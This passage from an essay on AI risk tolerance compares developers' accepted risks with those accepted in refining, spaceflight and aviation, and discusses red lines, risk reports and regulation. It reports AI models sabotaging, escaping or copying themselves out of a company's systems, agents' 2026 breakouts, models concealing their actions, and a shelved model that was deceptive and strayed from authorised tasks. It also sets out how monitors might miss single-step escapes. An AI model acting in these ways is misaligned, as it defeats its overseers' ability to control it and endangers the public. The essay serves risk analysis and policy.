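Companies can also be too cautious despite the ceiling, because they don't receive all the benefits of their products. If society stood to gain $10 trillion from the agents, by curing diseases for instance, the plan would be worthwhile for society up to a one-in-ten chance of disaster, but the developer would still stop at one in 25. A company's risk tolerance is therefore a poor guide to society's, since it can be too high or too low.

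One partial remedy is to count society's losses in the company's assessment. In *Actionable Guidance for High-Consequence AI Risk Management*, Barrett, Hendrycks and colleagues (2022) adapted a NIST scale for rating a risk's impact. They replaced "Nation" with "Nation or society as a whole" and added a list of factors that could lead to catastrophe. They wanted the result to fit companies' existing enterprise risk management, and noted that courts or insurers may come to expect developers to follow NIST's voluntary guidance. A developer using this scale would have to record the ten million deaths but would still decide for itself whether to accept that risk.

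### Recovering, transferring and accepting

Recovery is the last function of the Cybersecurity Framework, and it is a reasonable goal for most incidents. Anthropic's August 2026 *Risk Report* treats reversible and irreversible threats separately because a developer needs different evidence for each. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) summarises the company's argument about reversible threats, which is that a model would have to think about its plan so often that monitors would catch it at least once.

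Suppose monitors have a 90% chance of catching each bad act, independently of the others. Sabotage that takes five acts would go completely undetected once in 100,000 attempts, and staff who catch it can repair the damage. But an escape that takes one act would succeed once in ten attempts, and detecting it an hour later may not help.

Anthropic argues that it would probably catch and limit irreversible threats from inside the company as well. Mowshowitz is unconvinced that the company could reliably stop future models from copying themselves out of its systems, and he sees no reason to assume the harm would be small if its most capable model did so. A general rating such as "likely to be mitigated" seems least reliable here, because a single failure could cause irreversible harm.

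Transferring risk to insurers also has limits. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, reports that Anthropic warned investors in its October 2026 prospectus for a planned public share sale that it might be unable to insure against a catastrophic AI incident. Any single insurer, and perhaps even the whole insurance industry, might lack the capacity to cover one. Victims would bear any losses that insurers could not pay.

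The prospectus also warned of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", using "existential" literally, whereas SymphonyAI used it for a firm that becomes obsolete. Investors who dislike that risk can decline to buy the shares, but patients in the forty hospitals and people exposed to a loss of control can't opt out in the same way.

Acceptance of a risk normally lasts only until the next review. The insurer can accept a small risk of leaks this month and change its mind next month. But a developer that accepts a risk of permanent loss of control may be making a decision that nobody, including people not yet born, can revise.

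Some established standards let an organisation accept a risk if it has reduced other risks by at least as much, a principle known as "globally at least equivalent". Ziosi and colleagues question how well this principle applies to AI. An AI developer might claim that better protection against attacks on hospitals makes up for a higher chance of losing control of its agents. Such gains and losses can balance over many years and many ordinary risks, but a permanent loss would leave no later years in which gains could offset it. Ziosi and colleagues leave open whether one unacceptable risk should be enough to rule out a whole model.

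### Will smaller failures come first?

Refineries and airlines became safer partly by investigating accidents. If the first serious loss of control over AI is permanent, the most informative accident will come too late to help make AI safer.

The best reply is that agents will probably fail in small ways before they fail in a way that allows no recovery. The breakouts of 2026 support this. They did limited damage, but they led Anthropic to tighten its tests and American agencies to publish guidance.

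How reassuring this is depends on what share of escapes would be permanent. If one in eleven were permanent, and each escape were independent, there would be a 75 per cent chance of at least three lesser escapes before the first permanent one. If one in three were permanent, the chance would be only 30 per cent. Even at one in eleven, there would be about a 9 per cent chance that the very first escape was permanent.

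Warnings also help only if someone notices them. Mowshowitz points out that Anthropic noticed its own models' intrusions only after OpenAI's disclosure. The lessons then have to apply to the next model, but what a developer learns from clumsy agents may only help it catch other clumsy agents. Anthropic lists among the limits of its August assessment that abilities and tendencies might change suddenly as models grow, and that models might be better at acting covertly than the company believes.

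If engineers need a year to understand a failure and their company releases a stronger model every four months, the company will release three more models before they understand it. It is reasonable to expect warnings, but much less safe to assume that companies will understand them in time and slow down when they need to.

### What people tolerate elsewhere

Figures from other dangerous activities provide a comparison. The first two and the last come from the former ExxonMobil engineer whose essay MIRI published. The aviation figure comes from Campos and colleagues, who cite the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA).

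| Activity | Highest accepted chance | Period | Harm | Who runs the risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oil refining | About 1 in 10,000 | A year, from one hazard | One death | Trained, paid workers |
| Crewed spaceflight | 1 in 270 | One mission | Death of the crew | Astronauts who know the odds |
| Civil aviation | 1 in a billion | One hour of flight | A failure that prevents safe flight and landing | Passengers and crew |
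| The first atomic bomb | 3 in a million | One project | Death of everyone on Earth | Everyone, almost all unaware of it |

The refinery figure is a rough estimate by the engineer, who compares the risk that well-run American companies accept to an average American's yearly risk of dying in a car crash. The comparison holds up, since about 40,000 of some 340 million Americans die on the roads each year, or roughly 1.2 in 10,000. NASA set the spaceflight limit of one in 270 for commercial flights to the International Space Station, but the engineer estimates that the actual failure rate of crewed launches is well above that, at nearer 1 per cent.

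The aviation limit works out to one catastrophic failure in about 114,000 years of continuous flight. At that rate, an airline with 100 aircraft always in the air would have one such failure about every 1,100 years.

The last figure comes from the physicist Arthur Compton. Some scientists on the Manhattan Project feared that an atomic bomb might ignite the atmosphere, and Compton reportedly decided to leave the project if the chance was higher than three in a million. The figure was first published in 1959, in an article by the novelist Pearl Buck, so it is a recollection and not a wartime safety standard.

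It is also stricter than the refinery's for any one person, but looser in expected deaths. A three-in-a-million chance of death is about 33 times smaller than one in 10,000. But about 2.3 billion people were alive in 1945, so the expected number of deaths was nearly 7,000, compared with 0.0001 a year for the refinery hazard. Holding the expected deaths from human extinction to the refinery's level today would mean a yearly chance of about one in 80 trillion, and nobody could show that any argument about AI was that reliable.

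The figures therefore do not supply a tolerance for AI, but they do show how far the forecast risk exceeds Compton's limit. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) cites experts who put the chance of an AI-related catastrophe at 0.3 per cent by 2030 and 2 per cent by 2050. The lower estimate is a thousand times Compton's limit. The comparison is rough, because a catastrophe need not kill everyone and the forecast covers all developers together. A fairer comparison might shrink the gap by a factor of ten or a hundred without closing it.

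The MIRI essay similarly estimates that an international ban on superintelligence might reduce the risk of extinction by a factor of ten or 100, and huge spending on alignment by another factor of ten. Its author admits that these figures are guesses. A thousandfold reduction from the survey figure of 5 to 10 per cent would leave a risk of 50 to 100 in a million, still at least 16 times Compton's limit.

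Compton could rely on physicists who understood the relevant laws well enough to calculate whether the atmosphere could ignite. An AI developer could adopt a tolerance of three in a million, but it has no comparable calculation to show whether it meets that limit.

### Red lines and the advice to stop

Safety engineers often sort risks into three bands: intolerable whatever the benefit, worth reducing where practicable, and low enough to accept. A red line marks the edge of the first band. Jackson and colleagues trace the idea of red lines partly to the bans on chemical weapons, biological weapons and anti-personnel mines. Governments banned these weapons outright instead of trying to calculate an acceptable level of use. The European Union's AI Act likewise prohibits some uses of AI.

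A red line can spare a developer from estimating the probability of an unprecedented event, but people must still be able to tell when someone has crossed it. Jackson and colleagues find that most AI thresholds are too vague to enforce consistently. For example, a rule against "meaningful uplift" for makers of biological weapons covers the right danger, but two assessors could disagree about whether a particular model provides it.

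Where the line is drawn also matters. Nobody can usefully enforce a rule like "no permanent loss of control", because by the time anyone observes a violation it is too late. A rule like "no agent may copy itself to a computer outside the company" is easier to check and leaves time to act. But crossing this earlier line will often do no visible harm, so the company will be tempted to move it.

Mowshowitz expects AI companies to relax a risk threshold whenever crossing it seems harmless. In August 2026 Anthropic changed the wording of its thresholds for automated AI research and for new biological and chemical weapons. Mowshowitz thinks companies should sometimes be able to relax a rule, but should need much stronger reasons when a decision is pending, because people in a hurry to release a model will find excuses.

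People can also disagree about whether a model has crossed a red line. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. If developers have the final say on both where a red line sits and whether they have crossed it, the line is not much firmer than an ordinary risk tolerance.

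In the AI RMF, NIST advises that development and deployment "should cease in a safe manner" where severe harms are occurring, significant harms are imminent or "catastrophic risks are present", until people can manage the risks sufficiently. This goes further than a promise not to release a model because it also covers development, including that of agents no customer ever uses.

NIST says development should stop when catastrophic risks are "present", but the word is ambiguous. If it means any chance above zero, a developer that describes its catastrophic risk as "not negligible" should already have stopped. If it means a risk above the organisation's own tolerance, the developer decides when it has to stop. NIST does not prescribe a tolerance, and acknowledges that where people cannot agree on one, a risk-management framework may not yet be ready to use.

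The engineer in the MIRI essay describes refinery risks so serious that a company might shut down the whole plant if it could not reduce them even temporarily. But the engineer adds that companies first try every alternative, often including motivated reasoning. AI developers have the same incentive to avoid a shutdown, and there is much less agreement among them about what counts as a risk in the red zone.

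### What companies publish about the risk that remains

As of December 2025, the MIRI essay's author knew of no major AI company that had published anything like a concrete estimate of its residual risk. Anthropic had by then published a rating in words, calling the risk that its models' own misaligned actions would contribute substantially to a later catastrophe "very low, but not fully negligible" (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025, *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*).

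The company has since made such reports a regular practice. The February edition of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) covers all its models, including those it uses only internally, and takes its safeguards into account. It therefore does rate residual risk, in four categories:

| Danger | Rating in February 2026 |
|---|---|
| Models sabotage the organisations that use them | Very low but not negligible |
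| AI automates research and development, with dangerous results | Very low |
| People make known kinds of chemical or biological weapons | Very low but not negligible |
| People make new kinds of chemical or biological weapons | Low, with substantial uncertainty |

In a later update, Anthropic still rated the risk of misalignment "very low", but higher than before. Earlier versions of the model in question had, in rare cases, concealed what they were doing. According to Mowshowitz, the company argued in its August report that the risk was very low but rated it "low" to allow for its own uncertainty. This correction is sensible and fits Ord and colleagues' argument.

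Ratings in words are still hard to compare with any risk tolerance. If "very low" means one in 1,000 a year, the risk is more than 300 times Compton's limit, but if it means one in a million, the risk is within the limit. Anthropic's February report includes one helpful number, as it prioritizes sabotage that could raise the likelihood of a global catastrophe by half or more. But the absolute increase depends on the starting likelihood. An increase of half adds one in 2,000 to a likelihood of one in 1,000, and one in 20 to a likelihood of one in ten.

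The choice of categories also matters, because none of the four covers cyberattacks by criminals and the hospital attack would not appear. Mowshowitz finds it odd to leave cyber risks out of the main assessment, even if they are less catastrophic on their own.

Anthropic rates each risk in two ways: how much Anthropic adds to the danger from other developers, and how great the danger would be if every developer had similar models and practices. The second rating is valuable because the total risk can rise even when each developer adds only a little.

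Individuals are more willing to give numbers. Nolan reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has put the chance that AI destroys humanity at between 10 and 25 per cent. That estimate is consistent with a rating of "low", because the reports assess one company's present models and Amodei's estimate covers everyone's future ones. Low risks can also add up. If each of 20 successive half-yearly reports correctly found a one-in-200 chance of catastrophe, the chance over ten years would be nearly 10 per cent.

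In February, Anthropic concluded that its continued work passed a "societal cost-benefit test". It considered the risks low and thought that remaining a leading AI company let it do useful things, such as showing that safety practices are workable and informing the public about AI. This test is broader than shareholders' profit, but Anthropic itself estimated the risk, valued the benefits of its own continued existence and made the decision on behalf of people who had no vote.

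Outside reviewers are a partial check. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* found that the February report did not adequately support its "very low" rating for automated research. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) disclosed that Anthropic could have vetoed the review of the August report or removed parts of it, though it did neither. For the November review, METR had access to much more of the company's private information and the right to disclose any redactions.

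Anthropic has also given its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which has a say in who sits on its board, the power to request outside reviews and approve the reviewers. According to Mowshowitz, the trust did not request one for the August report. These arrangements make it harder for the company to fool itself, but they don't let outsiders reject a risk that the company has accepted.

### A release that OpenAI withheld

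A company can still refuse a risk voluntarily. OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October 2026, Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (2026). Saachi Jain, OpenAI's safety chief, said the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests. The Wall Street Journal had reported that the model was more deceptive and had trouble keeping to authorised tasks.

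This is good evidence that a company's own standards can stop a product it wanted to sell. In *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), OpenAI says that stricter requirements are slowing its releases. It released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November, so this refusal may have delayed the company by a few weeks. A developer might find it much harder to refuse if refusing meant stopping for a year while its rivals continued.

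Withholding a model from customers also protects against only some dangers. It would have prevented the hospital attack, because the gang needed a subscription, but not the loss of control, which began with agents the developer used for its own research. Anthropic's August report covers a model that is more capable than any the company had released and that it intends only for internal use. The important decision for such a model is how much access to give it inside the company, and customers never see that decision.

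### Regulators and national registers

Campos and colleagues argue that regulators should set the risk tolerance for AI through democratic processes, as the FAA does for aircraft. Developers now set it implicitly when they choose their safeguards, and outsiders can rarely work out what it is. Until regulators set it, Campos and colleagues want developers to state their tolerance, consult the public and justify any large departure from what other industries accept. A regulator would be as uncertain about the probabilities as a company, but it would not earn the $20 billion.

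A national risk register also suits catastrophes better than a company's register in some respects. A government counts deaths among its citizens whoever caused them, can add up the risks from several developers, and has ministers who answer to voters. It can also assign tasks that no AI company controls. In the hospital case, a health ministry could own the risk that forty hospitals fail at once, and pay for backups and spare beds.

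Britain's National Risk Register also shows the limits. Officials compile it mostly to help public bodies prepare for emergencies. The 2023 edition classed AI as a chronic risk, meaning a long-term challenge that can make many emergencies worse, and did not give it its own place on the matrix. In 2025 the government published a separate analysis of chronic risks. The chronic category is reasonable for AI that spreads misinformation or helps criminals, since those effects build up over years and appear in several places. It is less suitable for a loss of control, which could become an emergency within days and leave nothing to recover.

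If that emergency were added to the register, a minister would at least have to take responsibility for it. Planning for the aftermath would achieve little, so the minister's main task would be prevention. But the agents might be running on an American company's computers, and Britain could share the consequences without having any authority to switch the agents off. The minister would therefore need an agreement with the government that has that authority.
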